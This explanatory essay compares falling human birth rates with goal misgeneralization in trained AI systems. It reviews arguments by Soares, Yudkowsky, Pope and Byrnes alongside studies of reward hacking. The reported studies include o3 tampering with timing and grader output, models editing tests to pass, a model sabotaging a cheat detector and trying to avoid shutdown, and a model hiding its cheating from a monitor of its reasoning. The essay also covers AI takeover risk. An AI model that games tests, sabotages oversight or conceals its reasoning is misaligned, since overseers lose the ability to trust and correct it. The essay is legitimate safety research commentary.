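Soares argues that people could end up in the owner's position. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, he claims that humans trade fitness off against other things, which he hopes nobody disputes. He also argues, though he admits this is less obvious, that if an AI's objectives included goodness in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

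Soares imagines an AI inventing "goodness-condoms" that would let it get what it wanted from the stars without producing anything people would value. It wouldn't have to hate anyone to do this.

He also answers people who say that evolution never wanted anything, so humans can't have failed it. He agrees, but says this makes matters worse. If evolution did object to small families, we wouldn't care, and an AI might treat our objections the same way. It might notice that its plans conflict with some interpretations of human wishes, but also that those wishes are too muddled to count as clear goals.

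The claim depends on what "in the way that" means. If it refers to how much people's values serve fitness, the comparison isn't obviously grim. People largely indifferent to their genes have still produced a population of eight billion, and an AI that served goodness equally well might do a lot of good.

*If Anyone Builds It* rejects this hope. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that cared about people a little might keep a few of them on a small preserve and spend nearly everything else in the universe on something pointless, and they expect the real outcome to be far worse. A commenter who posts as lc describes a future with a billionth of a billionth of the value a well-made AI could have produced, and calls it practically, though not literally, nothing. People who compare that future with what it could have been will see almost no difference between it and extinction, but the difference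 is enormous to anyone who mainly wants their children to survive.

The claim may instead be about the kind of thing the AI would produce. Parents today have fewer children than they could, but those children are real and carry their parents' genes. An AI that treated goodness the way these parents treat reproduction would produce less goodness than it could, but what it did produce would be real. The future would contain almost nothing good only if a substitute replaced goodness, and contraception hasn't replaced children with a substitute.

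### Children without DNA

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with machinery that prevents disease. If every parent accepted it, billions of healthy, loved children might grow up in a world where no human genes remained. Each parent would have made a sensible decision about one child's health, without pushing any drive to an extreme. So moderate drives don't guarantee only a moderate loss on the outer objective.

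The thought experiment depends on a guess about what parents would choose. Kamyshev says he dislikes genetic engineering and would object to people without genomes. Many couples stopped using donor sperm once clinics could help men with fertility problems use their own. Some British women who carry a disease in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have had IVF that takes healthy mitochondria from another woman's egg. They could have avoided the disease more simply by using the donor's whole egg, but they chose the procedure in which about 99.9% of the child's DNA comes from the parents.

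Still, these parents were choosing between two healthy children, one related to them and one not. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether parents would replace their DNA in a child to remove that child's risk of illness. Many parents who prefer a related child would probably choose health, especially since the child would have the same personality.

Asking people directly might not settle the question. In another comment on Soares's essay, Martin Randall objects that people's answers to hypothetical offers are poor evidence of what they want, because even someone who secretly cared only about fitness would give the answer others approve of. Most parents, for example, would be embarrassed to say they loved a child for its DNA.

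The genes would survive even if most parents accepted the treatment. If one person in a hundred refused, about 80 million people would still have DNA, far more than there are chimpanzees. Groups like the Amish would probably refuse. The genes would disappear only if the treatment spread to everyone, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect in the long run.

It's also unclear whether the result would count as a failure. In a comment on Soares's essay, an AI researcher who posts as TurnTrout points out that "genes" and "information patterns" are equally good descriptions of what selection has favored throughout its history. If the new machinery carried the parents' inherited information in a different chemical form, the parents would have lost nothing under the second description. But if the machinery were the same in every child and carried nothing from the parents, they would have failed under both.

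### Do small differences grow as options widen?

Soares expects substitutes because the best options often lie at extremes, where similar goals lead to different choices. *Context disaster*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work with many articles on AI safety, makes this more exact. Let V be what people truly value, with zero standing for the result of never running the AI, and let U be what the AI maximizes. When the AI has few options, the one with the highest expected U may have a V above zero, but as it gains more, the new option with the highest expected U may have a V below zero, even though the AI's goal hasn't changed.

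Suppose abstinence gives a couple a pleasure score of 0 and no children, while ordinary sex scores 10 and leads to five surviving children. With contraception, sex scores 12, because the couple needn't worry about pregnancy, and leads to no children. A couple who cared only about pleasure would go from five children to none as soon as they could buy contraceptives. Real couples have about two because they also want children.

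A wider choice doesn't always make things worse. Let U be how well an option satisfies a drive, and V how well it serves the purpose the drive used to serve. Under what Arbital calls Goodhart's Curse, picking the option with the highest U also tends to pick one whose U overstates its V. Suppose U is V plus a random error, and V and the error are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. The option with the highest U out of 10 then has, on average, a U of 2.2 and a V of 1.1. With 1,000 options, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. The gap between U and V has roughly doubled, but so has V. More options do harm mainly when a few of them, such as contraceptive sex and fentanyl, satisfy the drive extremely well but are worthless or worse for the purpose it used to serve.

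TurnTrout thinks the argument from extremes proves too much. He imagines a copy of himself who differs only in valuing coffee at $40 a month. If small differences always grew into conflict, he and his copy would become enemies once either of them gained great power. But a copy with a billion dollars would still spend only $480 a year on coffee, because the desire for coffee can be satisfied.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives an example on the other side. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. Today both would cure painful diseases. With unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, and negative utilitarians might leave it empty so that nobody suffers. Neither goal has a point at which its holder has had enough, so whether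 small differences grow depends a lot on whether the desires behind them can be satisfied.

In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, TurnTrout adds that values guide a person's search for options and aren't the target of that search. A mother looks for ways to help her daughter, not for whatever would most strongly trigger her maternal feelings. That seems right about her own search, but other people also search for things that trigger her desires. Food companies test recipes to find ones people will keep eating, and drug dealers have moved to ever stronger opioids.

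### Drives or limits?

If people are moderate because their desires can be satisfied, they should stay moderate when they gain power, but they may not if other people, the law and short lives are what hold them back. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* leaves open both the possibility that human biology caps the reward, so that 16 descendants feel no better than three, and the possibility that people have simply lacked the intelligence or power to do anything worse.

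Kamyshev suggests that many people would secretly like to maximize, and that civilization is an agreement among them to settle for enough. Similarly, Shoshannah Tekofsky says in reply to Pace that a woman who paid surrogates to have hundreds of children would risk public condemnation and legal punishment, and that her children might be shunned.

But people stop having children long before others would object, which suggests that fear of other people is not the main limit. Few people condemn a rich couple for having a fourth child, and very few men donate sperm to as many as the ten families that British law allows each donor. Kamyshev replies that some people may now feel that having any children breaks the agreement, but then almost any birth rate would fit his theory. With children, the restraint seems to come mostly from what people want and the burden of raising each child.

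Other drives look different. Moulay Ismail, whom no law restrained, kept hundreds more women than he needed to father as many children as possible. If other people's resistance is what limits a person's desire for rank or possession, that limit disappears once he is strong enough to ignore them.

Human lives are too short to show whether even the desire for children would stay moderate. It might fade for good once satisfied, or it might keep returning, as hunger does after a meal. Some of the Genevan couples who stopped after two children wanted another once those children were older. If people stayed healthy and fertile for 600 years and wanted two more children every 30 years, each couple would have 40.

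A satiable desire can also lead to extreme behaviour when someone wants to be sure of satisfying it. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends giving AI systems the things they want when these are easy to provide, but concedes that systems vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, Grace argues that modest wants may not prevent this, because anyone who wants things to go a certain way has reason to control whatever gives them leverage over the outcome. Mehmed III had already inherited the Ottoman throne when he had his nineteen brothers strangled to make sure he kept it.

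## What does human fertility predict about trained AI systems?

Nobody can rerun human evolution to find out whether people would turn out the same way. Researchers can train as many AI systems as they can afford, though, and look for the pattern that human births show. The argument from birth rates to AI could support three predictions:

1. A trained system will pursue things that went along with a high score in training rather than the score itself, as people pursue sex and status rather than the spread of their genes.
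2. It will keep doing so once it understands the difference, as people have since they learned about genes.
3. Its pursuit of any one thing will level off, as the wish for children does in rich countries.

The human evidence that evolved drives level off is mixed. Most parents stop at two or three children, but Moulay Ismail kept far more women than he needed to have as many children as he could.

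### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Some of the first clear examples came from simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, in which a character jumps past monsters to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the monsters and ran to the end, often ignoring the coin.

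During training, getting the coin and running to the right earned the same score on every level, so nothing favoured the coin. Similarly, when sex usually led to children, wanting sex and wanting children had much the same result for our ancestors.

In another of their games, the agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which needed a key. The training levels had more chests than keys, so picking up every key helped it earn more reward. On levels with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for, which makes it more like Moulay Ismail than like a couple who stop at two children.

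In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues report a similar fault in the language model Gopher. They showed it worked examples of sums with two missing values, in which the solver asked for those values before answering. When they gave Gopher a sum with nothing missing, it often asked a pointless question anyway, such as what the value of 6 was.

In all these cases the score was correct and the system kept its skills in the new conditions, but it used them for the wrong goal. The cases therefore closely match misgeneralization in humans. They show that the first prediction can come true, but not how often it will, because the researchers had looked for training conditions in which both goals scored equally well. Langosco and colleagues also found that putting the coin in a random place on as few as 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Our ancestors had almost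 no equivalent of those levels, since few of them could reliably separate sex from births.

### Systems that go after the score

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the developers didn't intend. It can happen because the score may be a bad measure of what they wanted. Human evolution had no developers, so we can compare only what selection favoured with what people want. Human birth rates are therefore evidence about the gap between a system's score and its drives, but not about how well developers will choose their scores.

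A system that breaks a test to get a high score looks more like a fitness maximizer than like a couple using contraception. Its closest human counterpart may be a fertility doctor who secretly uses his own sperm. If most AI systems broke tests this way, the first prediction would be wrong, because they would be pursuing the score itself.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, described several cases of AI models cheating in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to make a program run faster. It searched the computer's memory for the answer the grading program had already computed, returned that answer, and tampered with the timing so that its program seemed almost instant. METR caught models cheating in about 30% of 128 runs on one set of research tasks, but in under 1% of 1,087 runs on another. Much of the difference is probably because models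 could read the whole scoring program in the first set.

METR then asked o3 ten times whether this approach fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. This supports the second prediction, because the model could tell what the user wanted and cheated anyway.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, separates the score from the instructions more cleanly by altering the automatic tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model could then pass only by ignoring the instructions or tampering with the tests. In one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time.

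It is harder to tell which learned drive produces the cheating. The models were not being trained during the METR and ImpossibleBench tests, so passing brought them no reward. A model that cheats anyway may have a drive to make tests pass, left over from training in which passing was rewarded. This would be like a taste for sugar in someone who already has plenty of food, and it fits the first prediction.

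Other results suggest a broader drive to score well. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on about a thousand harmless examples of gaming a grading method, such as filling an essay with words a grader was known to count. Afterwards, the model tended to pick less knowledgeable graders when it had a choice. It also gave disturbing answers on unrelated subjects, including fantasies about ruling as a dictator, and tried to avoid shutdown.

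*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, reports the same kind of spread in more realistic training. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with imaginary criminals. When they asked it to work on a program for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

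Human birth rates don't predict that learning to cheat can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. Couples who took up contraception didn't become dishonest in the rest of their lives. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about people who cheat, so learning to cheat may make it act like such a person in general. In the Anthropic experiment, telling the model in one sentence that cheating was acceptable in that setting didn't stop the cheating, but it cut the other bad behaviour by 75% to 90%.

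### Do AI systems stop at enough?

Researchers have tested levelling off much less than reward hacking. The most direct test is *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), which gave two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple tasks in which a quantity is good up to a point and harmful beyond it. At each of a trial's 100 steps, the model read the current quantities and its latest reward, then chose how much to consume or harvest. The researchers ran ten trials at a time.

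Two of the tasks involved homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity near a target, as the body does with its temperature. The reward fell if the quantity was too low or too high. Another task involved diminishing returns, where each extra unit was worth less than the one before. The table shows how Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta summarise the results in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*.

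| Task | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Harvest a resource that regrows | One took too little and fell into a pointless back-and-forth pattern. The other took too much, but never used the resource up. |
| Keep one quantity at its target | Both mostly succeeded. |
| Keep two separate quantities at their targets | Both often pushed one far past its target, and sometimes neglected the other. |
| Divide a limited harvest between two goods with diminishing returns | Both often took only one good. They did much better after a hint to balance the two. |

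When a model failed, it had usually done the task well for a while first, and it seldom recovered. In one case the model consumed more at each step than at the step before. Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the models drift towards maximizing a single quantity without limit.

That would count against the third prediction, but the evidence is weak. The paper gives examples of failures but no overall failure rate, so we can't tell how often a model ran away. Both models were small and date from 2024. They also did well with a single target, which suggests that they can treat a quantity as something to have enough of.

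Pihlakas and colleagues also raise a simpler explanation. A language model predicts what comes next in a text, and after dozens of steps the text consists largely of its own earlier choices. If the model happens to raise its consumption three times in a row, the most likely continuation is another rise. It would then reach an extreme without any drive to consume more. Language models also fail at long tasks in other ways. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine business, and some runs collapsed because the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot its orders.

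Their other explanation is closer to the human question. They suspect that developers train language models on rewards that simply add up the amounts of different goods. Suppose an agent can harvest ten units at each step, divided between two goods. If the reward for each good is the square root of its amount, five units of each give 2.24 + 2.24, or about 4.5, while ten units of one good give only 3.2. If the reward is the total amount, both choices give 10, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring one good, and training would never teach it to balance the two.

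*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), an older study, also found mixed results. Researchers told nine models to win points in a game in which some choices would bring pain or pleasure. Four of the nine, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly gave up points once the described pain or pleasure passed a certain level. One aim can therefore limit another in a language model, as the burden of a third child limits the wish for one, although the pain in this study was only described in the prompt.

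*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) had several copies of a model share a simulated fishery for up to twelve months. All seven of the freely downloadable models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, emptied it in the first month and earned 20 out of a possible 120. Greed could explain this, but so could expecting the others to take everything, which would leave little to gain from holding back.

More recent models still have trouble judging when to stop, according to *SimulCost* (2026), a test in which language models choose the settings for physics simulations and every attempt uses computing time. Experts who read the logs found that some models reached a good enough result early but kept looking for the best one, although the instructions said that each attempt added to the computing total. They also found that some accepted the first stable result when another needed less computing. Both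 faults were common, so the problem seems to be poor judgment about when to stop more than a drive to continue without limit.

### Where satiety comes from

Human satiety is a product of selection. An animal that kept eating long after it was full would be slower and have less time to find mates, so selection favoured bodies that signal when to stop. People also have many needs, such as sleep, warmth and company, that grow more urgent when neglected, and this helps keep any one drive in check.

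Training doesn't automatically teach a neural network when to stop. A system learns to stop only if continuing lowers its score. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earned reward by cutting down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As it became better at cutting, it destroyed nearly the whole forest and earned almost nothing for a long time. It learned to leave enough trees standing only after that. If training had ended earlier, the agent would have kept cutting everything.

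Developers can write limits into the reward, but this doesn't guarantee that a system will do its job. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents whose rewards are limited in the way that hunger is, and which satisfy the reward without solving the task, much as a person who lives on sweets satisfies their hunger without being well fed. In 17 runs of one version, every agent reached the goal at least once, but 16 finished with a score below 0.1. The other scored almost 1.

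Language models may also learn some restraint from human writing, in which people usually stop eating when they are full and have two or three children. But that writing also describes misers and gamblers. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), Lee, Shin and colleagues had models play slot machines, and the models went bankrupt much more often when they could choose their own bets and targets.

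So the third prediction has the least support. People's restraint in having children depends on features of human life that a trained system may lack, and researchers testing language models for restraint have found it only some of the time.

### Did evolution train people once, or billions of times?

Some researchers think we shouldn't use the human case to predict anything about AI. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, agrees that what people value has almost nothing to do with genetic fitness, but denies that this tells us how far a trained AI system will stray from its training.

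Pope's reason is that evolution doesn't train people directly. It builds a brain, which then learns from pleasure, pain and surprise, none of which refer to genes. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time evolution takes to make one. To copy this arrangement, a developer would have to build a learner whose own training signal left out what the developer cared about, let it learn billions of times more than the process that built it, and leave it unsupervised. Pope compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps, whose exploding cars teach other companies nothing useful. By contrast, when developers train a language model, nearly all the computing goes into adjusting its weights towards the score they chose.

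Pope also thinks people misdescribe the change from ancestral to modern life when they say that evolution trained humans on the savannah and then released them into a world with contraception. A woman who grows up in Seoul has never lived on the savannah. Her brain learned in Seoul, so Pope counts her as a fresh training run on different data.

Much of the evidence on births supports him. Women in Niger want much larger families than young South Koreans do, and the difference probably comes mostly from their surroundings, not their genes.

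But some of the evidence involves the same people in new conditions. Births in Romania jumped in the year after the 1966 abortion ban, although women's wishes can hardly have changed in that time. This is a small example of a system trained in one environment behaving differently in another, which Pope says the human record lacks.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that capable minds generally drift away from what shaped them. If they do, you think there is a 90% chance that humans would ignore their genetic fitness, and if they don't, a 30% chance. Learning that humans do ignore it should then raise your estimate from 50% to 75%. In Pope's view, the odd way evolution works made this outcome almost certain whether or not capable minds generally drift, so the two probabilities are about equal and your estimate should stay at 50%.

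Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that if civilisation had developed slowly over millions of years and people consciously tried to spread their genes, it would be crazy not to let that affect our expectations about AI. Since that outcome would have been reassuring, the actual one must be at least slightly worrying. This is correct as a point about probability, but it doesn't show how worried to be. If the reassuring outcome was almost impossible from the start, as Pope believes, its absence is very weak evidence about AI.

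Mowshowitz also questions Pope's three conditions. He thinks the inner learner need only be better at the things that matter, not billions of times stronger, and he sees no reason why anyone must create it deliberately. He also points out that survival and reproduction do supervise human culture. For example, a community of celibate monks can't grow through births. This supervision has weakened as culture has changed faster. Fresh training runs don't reassure him either, because if a person's wants depend so heavily on what they learn from, an AI system's wants may change each time developers train a new one on new data with new methods.

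### A designer who left for 100,000 years

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, reviews the dispute and partly agrees with each side. Like Pope, he thinks natural selection is a poor match for gradient descent. He instead compares the genome to the program that engineers write and a human lifetime to a training run. To keep the lesson of the human case, he replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev.

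In a thought experiment, Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants each person to spread their genes about as well as they can, given what everyone else is doing. She can't give them that aim directly, so she gives them a dislike of injury, a taste for sugar and other sensible drives, and tests groups of them in Africa until they behave as she hoped. When she returns in 2025, she finds people taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them, exploring imaginary worlds on a screen, and using contraception.

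Byrnes doesn't think anyone can work out whether Ev would be pleased, because she is fictional and several different aims could have led her to make the same ancestral humans. Byrnes claims only that developers who choose an AI system's drives should expect to be surprised, as Ev would be, and that some of the surprises may be unpleasant. This avoids most of the argument about which measure of fitness to use, because Ev would be surprised under any of them.

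The story of Ev explains better than the usual comparison between evolution and AI training why fertility fell as people gained power. The drives Ev gave people worked until people invented options she hadn't tested, many of which satisfied the drives more directly. An AI system that works for years and invents its own technology would have many more chances to find such options than one that answers questions and then stops.

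### Systems that can read about their goals

Human drives evolved long before people knew about genes, so selection could only strengthen motives that a brain with no concept of genes could have.

Language models usually acquire concepts before motives, the reverse of the order in human evolution. Developers first train a model to predict vast amounts of text, which covers honesty, helpfulness and often their own published plans for their models. When they then adjust its behaviour with rewards, the model already has some concept of what they want, so training can attach a motive to it. The Anthropic experiment supports this. The sentence that allowed cheating didn't change how much the model cheated, but it changed what the model learned about how to behave elsewhere.

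This weakens the first prediction, because an AI system could come to want what its developers described, whereas no ancestral human could have wanted to spread genes. But the system could also form a motive around the score, since it has also read about graders and tests. o3's answers to METR show that a model can know what a user wants without acting on it. Human history can't show which motive is more likely to form, because only one of them was possible for our ancestors.

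Byrnes summarises a related argument from Quintin Pope and another AI researcher, Beren Millidge, that it is often easier to know what you want than how to get it. Byrnes can't make a super-plague, for example, but he is firmly against anyone making one. An AI system that had learned human preferences might likewise apply them to things that nobody yet knows how to do. Yudkowsky makes the opposing argument that experience corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken values. An engineer with wrong ideas about physics builds bridges that fall down, whereas a couple who stop at one child never see evidence that they have made an error.

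### Testing and retraining

Natural selection still acts on human births, but it may need a century or more to reverse low fertility. Developers can find a fault in a model and retrain it within weeks. They can also create conditions in which two goals lead to different behavior, as Langosco and colleagues did in their coin experiment. The equivalent in human evolution would have been to give early humans contraception and select only those who still had large families.

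Retraining sometimes hides a fault without removing it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever it wrote about cheating in its working notes. The model kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it. The Anthropic team gave its cheating model ordinary safety training based on conversations. That model then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved on longer tasks it worked on by itself. Both are cases of the same problem, because the training covered one set of conditions and the drive appeared in another.

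Byrnes thinks testing before release can give only limited confidence in a system that keeps learning, because nobody can test its reactions to options it hasn't yet invented. He gives more weight to supervision while the system is running. Ev stayed away for 100,000 years, but developers could check on their systems every day. How much this helps depends on whether people can still follow what the systems are doing, and he is mostly pessimistic that they can.

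A commenter on Byrnes's review is more hopeful, arguing that AI abilities have grown fairly smoothly, so developers learn from each generation of models and can add whatever was missing when they train the next. The commenter accepts that this could fail if AI systems began improving themselves without people involved. One reply, which its writer admitted was uncharitable, described this argument as expecting no sudden break because there hasn't been one yet. Someone watching births before reliable birth control could have made the same mistake, since sexual desire had led to large families for as long as anyone could remember.
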